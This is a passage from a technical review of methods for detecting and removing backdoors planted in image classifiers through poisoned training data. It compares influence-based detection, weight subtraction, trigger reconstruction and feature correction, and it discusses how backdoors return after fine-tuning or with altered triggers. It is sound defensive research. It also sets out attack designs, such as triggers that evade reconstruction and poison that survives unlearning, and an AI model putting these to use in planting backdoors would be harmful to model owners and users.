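Counting image $i$ slightly more in training would move the model's weights in the direction $-H^{-1}g_i$, and multiplying that movement by $g_{te}$ gives the change in the test loss. A high score means that the image pushed the model towards its answer. The paper's formula has a minus sign in front, which would reverse the scores, but its description of the method matches the version here. $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so Li and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC.

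EK-FAC scores alone flag too many clean images. Δ-Influence therefore measures how every score changes when the owner gives the misclassified image a random label and applies a random distortion, such as a blur, rotation or colour shift. The scores of poisoned images should fall sharply, because training on them made the model answer "airplane" when it sees white pixels, which conflicts with the new label. The scores of clean images usually change less, and in no consistent direction.

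One alteration is a weak test, so the method uses several. It flags a training image if the image's score drops past a threshold under nearly all of them. Allowing one exception worked in most cases. Compared with changing both the picture and the label, changing only the label found almost as much poison or more, but flagged many more clean images. Changing only the picture missed much of the poison.

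On CIFAR-10 with 500 patched images, the same number as in the running example, Δ-Influence found 99.1% of the poisoned images, missing four or five. Of the images it flagged, 17.6% were poisoned, so it flagged about 2,800 in total. EK-FAC alone found 67.1% of the poisoned images, and only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

In a harder test, 125 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100 were poisoned with a faint trigger spread over the whole picture. The numbers of flagged images here are calculated from the published percentages.

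| Method | Poison found | Flagged images that are poisoned | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 100% | 2.9% | about 4,300 |
| EK-FAC | 96.8% | 0.9% | about 13,400 |

Δ-Influence found all 125 poisoned images, but about 97% of the images it flagged were clean. This is hard to avoid when poison is so rare, because wrongly flagging just 8% of the clean images adds some 4,200 of them to the flagged set.

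Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged images. Δ-Influence reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two CIFAR datasets, and EK-FAC did so in three. On Imagenette, both methods removed the trigger, which makes the harm from wrongly flagging clean images easier to see.

| Trigger on Imagenette | Accuracy after EK-FAC | Accuracy after Δ-Influence |
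|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.7% | 79.7% |
| Faint pattern | 72.4% | 75.4% |

For the patch, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49.0% to 66.7% with five misclassified test images instead of one.

The third attack was Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues also used. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet removing the flagged images stopped the attack. Removing the other 80.6% of the poison had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned images cause nearly all of the attack's effect. That seems likely, but the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, and they didn't test whether removing those helped stop the attack.

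Starting from a poisoned training image is less reliable than starting from a misclassified test input. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, a search that started from a training image found 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time. Li and colleagues say a training image is a suitable starting point when the trigger looks the same in training and in use, so the owner in the running example could start from one of her 50 poisoned images.

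Choosing the thresholds may be harder. Li and colleagues tuned them on a validation set to balance detection against false alarms. An owner can measure both only if she knows which examples are poisoned. The 5,000 images from the random check would work, but an owner who has only one wrong prediction has nothing to tune on.

### False alarms change which unlearning method is best

After Δ-Influence flags the images, retraining and fine-tuning give the best results. SSD and SCRUB also remove the trigger, but the model loses a lot of accuracy. This reverses the ranking of methods in Goel and colleagues' benchmark, where the list of poisoned data contained no false alarms but was usually incomplete.

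The earlier dilution calculation explains SSD's trouble. If a share $\pi$ of the flagged images is really poisoned, and the poison makes up a share $p$ of the training set, a weight that clean images don't use has an importance ratio of

$$r=\frac{\pi\,a}{p\,a}=\frac{\pi}{p}.$$

In the CIFAR-100 example, $p$ is 0.25%. A list without false alarms would give such a weight a ratio of 400, but with $\pi$ at 2.9% the ratio is about 12, barely above the usual threshold of 10. Any trigger weight that the model also uses for clean images is likely to fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch these weights would damage the model.

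Retraining loses only the information in the discarded clean images, and many similar images can supply the same information. The risk is that some poisoned images are missed, and how many can be missed safely depends on the attack. Li and colleagues found that the faint pattern survived unless they removed nearly all its images, whereas the patch could be removed even when more of its images were missed. On CIFAR-100, it had also taken 350 images to implant the patch, compared with 125 for the faint pattern.

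### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

An owner who knows what the trigger looks like may not need to find the poisoned images in the training data. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues fine-tune the poisoned model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label. This strengthens the backdoor, and the resulting change in the weights is the "trigger vector". They then subtract a multiple $c$ of that vector from the original poisoned weights. They call the method TBAR (trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic), and it makes the same kind of edit as CUTS.

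Subtraction can spare the model's ordinary abilities only if the backdoor has a direction of its own among the weights. To test this, Abdelraheem and colleagues split the change since pretraining into a scaled trigger vector $\tau_t$ and a remainder $\tau_c$. With $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights and $f$ for the predicted class, they measure

$$\begin{aligned}\xi={}&\Pr_{\text{clean }x}\big[f(x;\theta_0+\tau_c)\neq f(x;\theta_0+\tau_c+\tau_t)\big]\\&+\Pr_{\text{triggered }x}\big[f(x;\theta_0+\tau_t)\neq f(x;\theta_0+\tau_c+\tau_t)\big].\end{aligned}$$

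The error was low, which supports the idea that the two behaviours are separate. The result on triggered images is the stronger evidence, because it means that adding the trigger vector alone to the pretrained model reproduces the backdoor. The low error on clean images only repeats the finding that the edit changes few ordinary predictions, since $\theta_0+\tau_c$ is the repaired model and $\theta_0+\tau_c+\tau_t$ is the poisoned one.

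The main tests used CLIP with 3% of the training data poisoned and 2,000 fresh triggered images for the edit. On CIFAR-100, the patch's success rate fell from 99.96% to 0.02%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.77% to 85.61%. A trigger vector from a model trained on ImageNet also worked on a model trained on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, where the same patch led to a different label. The edit reduced the attack's success rate there from 91.20% to 0.99%, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

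These results come from extensively pretrained models, and Abdelraheem and colleagues think the pretraining helps to separate the two behaviours. CUTS also corrected wrong labels best on pretrained models. Even among pretrained models, the loss of accuracy varies. Removing the patch lowered accuracy from 76.99% to 67.48% on a convolutional version of CLIP trained on SUN397.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

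If nobody has seen the trigger, the owner can try to reconstruct it from the model. Neural Cleanse (2019) is the classic method. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that, when stamped on clean images, makes the model assign them to that class. If the pattern for one class is much smaller than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor to that class.

Later methods improved the search or reduced the amount of clean data it needs. DECREE (2023) works on encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image into a list of numbers and don't need a fixed set of classes. It looks for a small pattern that gives every image nearly the same list. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the pattern had to reach 14.7% of its maximum possible size on a clean CLIP model. On poisoned models, it had to reach only 2.1% when the trigger was a patch, 4.5% when it was blended noise and 9.2% when it was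 a slight warp of the image.

To combine TBAR with DECREE, they stamped the reconstructed pattern on clean images and checked which class the poisoned model predicted. They then used those images and that class in place of the real trigger and label. The table compares the two settings on a CLIP model trained on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the attack's success rate, in per cent.

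| Trigger | Before the edit | Trigger known | Trigger reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| Blended noise | 61.39 / 99.67 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| Warp | 61.32 / 93.12 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 56.85 / 0.64 |

CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, left accuracy at about 51% for all three triggers. Reconstructing the trigger removed the attack almost as well as knowing it, but reduced accuracy more when the trigger covered the whole picture. On a larger CLIP model, the patch still worked 15.28% of the time after reconstruction, compared with 0.14% when the trigger was known.

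Abdelraheem and colleagues also choose the size of the subtraction, $c$, differently depending on whether the trigger is known or reconstructed. With a known trigger, they try a range of values on a small validation set. Changing the value by 10% made almost no difference in their test. With a reconstructed trigger, they raise $c$ until the reconstructed pattern stops working, then usually continue for ten more steps because the real trigger keeps weakening for a while. They stop sooner if ordinary accuracy falls below 90% of its starting value for the smaller model or 98% for the larger one.

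The blended-noise model kept 90.5% of its starting accuracy, so the accuracy floor may well have stopped that search. An owner needs clean data to apply this rule, and the floor she sets may largely determine how much accuracy the model loses.

Reconstructing the trigger can also fail. DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP, an attack with a patch optimised for CLIP, so TBAR can remove that backdoor only if the owner knows the trigger. In another test, the pattern reconstructed for a sine-wave trigger made both the backdoored model and a clean CLIP model predict "television", but the attacker's label was "banana". Abdelraheem and colleagues found the right label by comparing the two models' scores, which requires a clean copy of the model.

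### Unlearning without keeping the deleted images

RELOAD, the method of Newatia and colleagues, is "forget-set-free" in a narrow sense. They designed it so that a company could delete a person's records immediately and unlearn them later. In place of the records, it keeps the saved gradient described earlier, which has one number per weight. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the summed loss, the subtraction is

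$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_f)=\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{tr})-\nabla\mathcal{L}(S_{tr}\setminus S_f).$$

With the saved gradient, the owner no longer needs the 50 poisoned images, but she still has to know which ones to leave out of the retain set. The 450 hidden images are in both terms on the right, so their gradients cancel and the saved gradient doesn't help her find them.

RELOAD also selects weights in a very different way from SSD. It computes a "knowledge value" for each weight,

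$$\text{KV}_i=\frac{|\partial_i\mathcal{L}(S_f)|+\epsilon}{|\partial_i\mathcal{L}(S_{tr})|+\epsilon},$$

where $\partial_i$ is the derivative with respect to weight $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and resets the weights with the lowest values. Newatia and colleagues reason that a weight already well fitted to the deleted examples has little gradient left on them. However, a weight that has nothing to do with those examples also has a gradient near zero. The rule may therefore reset weights that the model needs, which would leave the later fine-tuning to repair them.

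In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD restored clean-label accuracy to a high level at every discovery rate tested. This is surprising at the lowest rate, when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified, because about 90 were still in the fine-tuning data.

A difference in the data may explain this. Newatia and colleagues describe a variant of the task in which they correct the identified examples and return them to the retain set, and say they otherwise recreated Goel and colleagues' settings. If the CIFAR-10 result comes from this variant, RELOAD had extra help from the corrected examples. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have been too short for the reset weights to relearn the trigger from the 90 hidden images. A longer run could test this.

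The CIFAR-100 results add to the doubt. Bad Teacher, which had largely failed in the original benchmark, did better than RELOAD on CIFAR-100, though it used much more computation. Either RELOAD also did badly on this dataset, or the two sets of experiments differ in some important way.

### Correcting features while the model runs

Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, leaves the poisoned weights alone and changes what happens when someone uses the model. The method works on the features $h$, the list of numbers that the network's last layer turns into class scores. From 2,000 clean images, it estimates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then measures how unusual each new input is:

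$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if clean images rarely vary in that direction. Yu sets the threshold so that about 10% of clean images exceed it. When an input exceeds the threshold, the method replaces its features with the average features of clean images from every class except the attacker's. The owner therefore has to know the attacker's label but not the trigger. However, Yu used triggered images once, to choose the settings.

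On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 99.5% to 7.1%. The warp trigger was the hardest to remove and still worked 27.7% of the time. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the attacker's class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

Those figures don't measure whether the method restores the correct label. It gives every flagged input the same features, so the model gives them all the same label. The model no longer labels a triggered frog image as an airplane, but its new label has only about a one in nine chance of being right. When Yu reset every input this way in a control experiment, accuracy was 9.8%, as expected if the model always gives the same answer. InstantForget can therefore block an attack, but the owner would do better to treat a flagged input as "unknown" than to trust its new label.

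The method also works only as well as its detector. With the same settings, the detector transferred well to six of eight network types, but it flagged only 10.1% of triggered inputs on VGG16-BN and 27.2% on EfficientNet-B0. The VGG16-BN figure is about the same as the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images.

Yu also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep triggered features close to the centre of the clean ones. The detector still flagged 96.9% of triggered inputs, but the attack worked 99.6% of the time. All flagged inputs get the same label, so that label must have been the one the attacker wanted. An owner could catch this failure by checking which class the model gives to the replacement features.

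A simpler edit, removing the direction in which the trigger shifts the features, mostly fails. Even with matched pairs of clean and triggered images, Yu's edit left attack success rates of 68.3% for the warp, 88.8% for blended noise and 94.1% for a sine wave, though it cut the patch's rate to 13.9%. By the last layer, the trigger's direction is almost parallel to the one the model uses to recognise the attacker's class. The edit changes the prediction only if it erases that class's entire lead over the next-highest-scoring class.

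TBAR removed the blended noise and the warp by subtracting a direction from the weights rather than the features. It can therefore change the early layers, where the network may still represent the trigger separately from the attacker's class. This may be why it worked, but the explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Known poison | Clean data | Training data | Extra training | Known failure |
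|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | One triggered input that the model gets wrong | None, apart from tuning | All | Retraining or fine-tuning | Flags thousands of clean images when poison is rare |
| TBAR, known trigger | The trigger and the attacker's label | A small validation set | None | Brief fine-tuning | Lost 9.5 points of accuracy on one convolutional network |
| TBAR with DECREE | None | Yes, for reconstruction and validation | None | Brief fine-tuning | DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP |
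| RELOAD | Which images to leave out | None | Retain set and a saved gradient | Fine-tuning to convergence | Worse than Bad Teacher on CIFAR-100 |
| InstantForget | The attacker's label | 2,000 images and a validation set | None | None | An attacker who prepares for it; two network types |
| Potion | At least one image, preferably more | None | Stored importances | None | Wrong labels without a trigger |
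| REM | Some of the corrupted images | None | All | About a tenth of the original training time | Lower scores on full-size networks |

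## Whether the trigger is really gone

When the PTN search finishes, the owner knows only that poison-label accuracy on her identified images has fallen below a set fraction of its original value (20% in the published experiments). With 50 identified images, the search can stop while the model still labels nine of them "airplane". About five of the 50 really are airplanes, so the trigger may still work on four of the other 45, or 9%. With only 45 images to test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 19% at 95% confidence.

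Because these images also guided the edit, even a perfect score on them would not rule out a failure rate of 6% or more. Schoepf and colleagues warn that their method could give owners a false sense of security and tempt them to stop filtering their data.

### How loose the stopping rule is

The same 20% stopping fraction allows more failures when there are more classes. In CIFAR-100, only about one poisoned image in a hundred belongs to class zero, so nine unchanged images out of 50 would mean the trigger still works on about 17% of images from the other classes. This may partly explain why Potion healed 97.28% of the white-pixel poison on Imagenette but only 70.83% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An owner who can label her images by hand could remove the real airplanes first and then choose a much lower stopping fraction.

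When only one poisoned image has been identified, meeting the stopping rule is very weak evidence that the trigger is gone. Potion's search repeatedly increases a setting that controls how many weights it edits. Schoepf and colleagues ran the CIFAR tests with three step sizes, multiplying that setting by 1.01, 1.1 or 2 each time, and Potion healed 50.07%, 68.01% and 80.64% of the poison respectively. The largest step probably did best because it overshot the stopping point, but the model's owner couldn't tell the three results apart.

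With more images, she can get a better estimate by repeating the search. The search takes about 11 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network, so she could run it five times, leaving out a different ten images each time, and test each edited model on the ten images left out of its search. These tests don't cover hidden poison that looks different from the poison she has found.

### When the known poison doesn't represent the rest

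Goel and colleagues assume that the identified poison is a random sample, but they leave open how large it has to be and what else makes it representative enough for unlearning to work. Suppose an attacker makes the trigger pixels bright white in half of the poisoned images and light grey in the other half, and a detector finds only bright ones. The search could then finish with the grey trigger still working. In the closest published test, Potion failed on the moving trigger when given one known image, but the tiny sample could have caused that as much as its bias.

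Clean images on the list cause a different problem. Let $\phi$ be the share of listed images that are actually clean. A healed CIFAR-10 model should still give the dataset's label to nearly all of these, and to the tenth of the poisoned images that really are airplanes. Its accuracy on the list is therefore about

$$\phi+0.1\,(1-\phi),$$

which is above 20% whenever $\phi$ is more than about 11%. No healed model can then meet the stopping rule, so the search would keep lowering the threshold until it damaged the model. When Δ-Influence searched CIFAR-10 for patched images, 82% of those it flagged were clean. A healed model would score about 84% on that list.

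Neither Goel and colleagues nor Schoepf and colleagues tested lists with false alarms. SSD lost accuracy when it used the lists from Δ-Influence, which supports the general concern about false alarms but doesn't test the PTN search. An owner can find the false alarms among 50 photographs by looking at them, but this is harder with thousands of flagged images.

The attacker may also have planted a second trigger. Suppose that, besides the images with white pixels, 100 images carry faint stripes and the label "ship". If the owner has found none of these, the search does not target the weights that link stripes to "ship", so it can finish normally and leave that backdoor intact. A careful check of a random tenth of the data would almost certainly find a striped image, since the chance of missing all 100 is less than one in 30,000. An owner who relied on a tip-off about one website, or on a detector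 built to find white pixels, could miss them all.

Even if she finds both triggers, she could miss one that still works if she measures them together. With 50 white-pixel images and ten striped ones, the search can stop when 11 of the 60 still get their poison label. If five of those are real airplanes and one is a real ship, the other five could all be striped images on which the trigger still works. Measuring accuracy separately for each pattern would show this. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Schoepf and colleagues tested two triggers in the same model.

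### Backdoors that come back

A trigger can stop working in every test after an edit and still return when someone trains the model further. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) measured how easily this happens. Min, Qin and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a small checkerboard patch and used five existing defences to clean models trained on it. They then fine-tuned each cleaned model for five epochs on 1,000 images, only five of which were poisoned.

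The defence ANP prunes suspicious neurons. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean data in different ways, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger before fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that got the attacker's label before and after the extra training.

| Model | ResNet-18, before | ResNet-18, after | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
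| Never poisoned | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 4.10 |
| ANP | 4.24 | 100 | 1.01 | 92.02 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 | 100 | 1.23 | 17.94 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 | 100 | 2.69 | 66.87 |
| FST | 0.78 | 100 | 0.38 | 85.08 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 | 100 | 4.67 | 100 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.48 |

The row for models that were never poisoned matters most. Five poisoned images weren't enough to teach those models the trigger, so the cleaned models must have kept something that made it easy to relearn. The results were more mixed on the larger network, where models cleaned with I-BAU resisted relearning fairly well. Min and colleagues chose five images because they found that ten would noticeably raise the attack's success even on a model that was never poisoned.

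The owner in the running example could run this experiment by accident if she fine-tuned her repaired model on 1,000 random images from the retain set, because about nine of them would be poisoned. With that many, even a perfectly repaired model might start to learn the trigger again.

To find out why the defences differ, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the poisoned model, $W_0$, with those of the cleaned one, $W_1$:

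$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

With the five ordinary defences, the attack's success rate rose above 20% at values of $t$ below 0.5 as the weights were moved back towards the poisoned model. With exact purification, it stayed low until the mix was more than 80% poisoned model. The researchers conclude that the ordinary defences stop too close to the poisoned model. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the weights further away. With it, the patch worked only 3.90% of the time after the same extra training on the ResNet-18.

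Exact purification means fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger but have their correct labels. Min and colleagues call it impractical because a defender rarely knows the trigger. But an owner who has found 50 images with white pixels in the same corner knows it, and her random check also left her with 4,950 clean images to copy it onto. She could fine-tune on those without using the retain set. In the ResNet-18 test, exact purification lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a point. It may well suit her better than dampening if she can reproduce the trigger and the model has no second one.

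The study didn't test SSD or Potion, so it doesn't show whether a dampened trigger comes back as easily. It might, because dampening leaves any trigger weight below the selection threshold unchanged, and a few poisoned images might be enough to rebuild the rest. But dampening uses real poisoned images to choose the weights, which most of the defences in the table don't, so the trigger might be harder to restore.

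### Triggers that work again when altered

Even if the model's owner never trains it again, an attacker can still change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested six defences for image classifiers against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Four of the defences (I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and SAU) cut the average success rate of the original triggers to below 7%. With slightly altered triggers, the average rose to between 85% and 96% for an attacker who could see the model's weights, and to between 43% and 75% for one who could only query it. None of these six defences uses dampening, nor do the two they tested on CLIP.

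These figures overstate how much of the backdoor is left, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any classifier. When the attacker knew the weights, the altered triggers worked 79.31% of the time on defended models across four combinations of network and dataset, but they also worked 61.72% of the time on models that had never been poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the rates were 93.92% and 85.00%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, at 71.04% against 39.76%.

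Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the models. They picked out the neurons that respond to the trigger in the poisoned model and compared their activity on triggered images with that in other models. Let $S_D^{(l)}$ be the similarity between the defended and poisoned models in layer $l$, and $S_C^{(l)}$ the similarity between a clean model and the poisoned one. Averaged over $N$ layers, their score is

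$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_D^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}}.$$

The score is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the poisoned one. Many defended models scored high even though the original trigger hardly worked on them. Models defended with FST, which resets the last layer, scored especially high, perhaps because the earlier layers still respond to the trigger. An owner can't calculate this score for her own model because she has no clean model to compare it with.

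Min and colleagues found a clearer difference between purified and clean models in a similar test. Small changes to the triggered images raised the attack's success rate on purified models by an average of 66 percentage points, but had little effect on clean models. When they reused the changes on models purified by a different defence, the attack worked only 32.1% of the time on average, so an attacker benefits from knowing which defence the owner used.

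### Tests an owner can run

The most useful test is to copy the trigger onto images that played no part in the edit, including any fine-tuning. If the trigger fails on all $n$ of them, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 images and 0.1% for 3,000. The owner should leave out real airplanes and test each image with and without the white pixels, since even a clean model occasionally mistakes a frog for an airplane. She should also count how many images with the trigger get the correct label, not just how many avoid the attacker's label. New photographs are better than her 4,950 clean training images, because the model may have memorised the training images' labels.

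She also needs to test the trigger in other corners and in larger, fainter and stronger versions. Min and colleagues, in one of their attacks, blended noise into the training images at a strength of 0.1 but used 0.2 when testing, so a test with only the training version can underestimate an attack. Published evaluations of defences give little assurance that a trigger is gone. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tested simple, visible patches and almost none tested an attacker who knew the defence. More than 73% of the defences had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they repeated some of the tests with harder datasets and less visible triggers, the defences did substantially worse than originally reported.

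If anyone is likely to train the model further, the owner should repeat the five-image test on a copy. She has no clean model to compare it with, but she could run the same test with a new pattern of similar size. If the model learns the old trigger from five examples but not the new one, the edit has probably left part of the backdoor behind. Fine-tuning the copy on clean images alone would be a weaker test because it gives the model no examples of the trigger to relearn from.

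Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* that attackers can also design poison around the unlearning step. A model that passes these tests may therefore fail them after a later edit, so the owner should repeat them each time she unlearns anything, including data people have asked her to delete.
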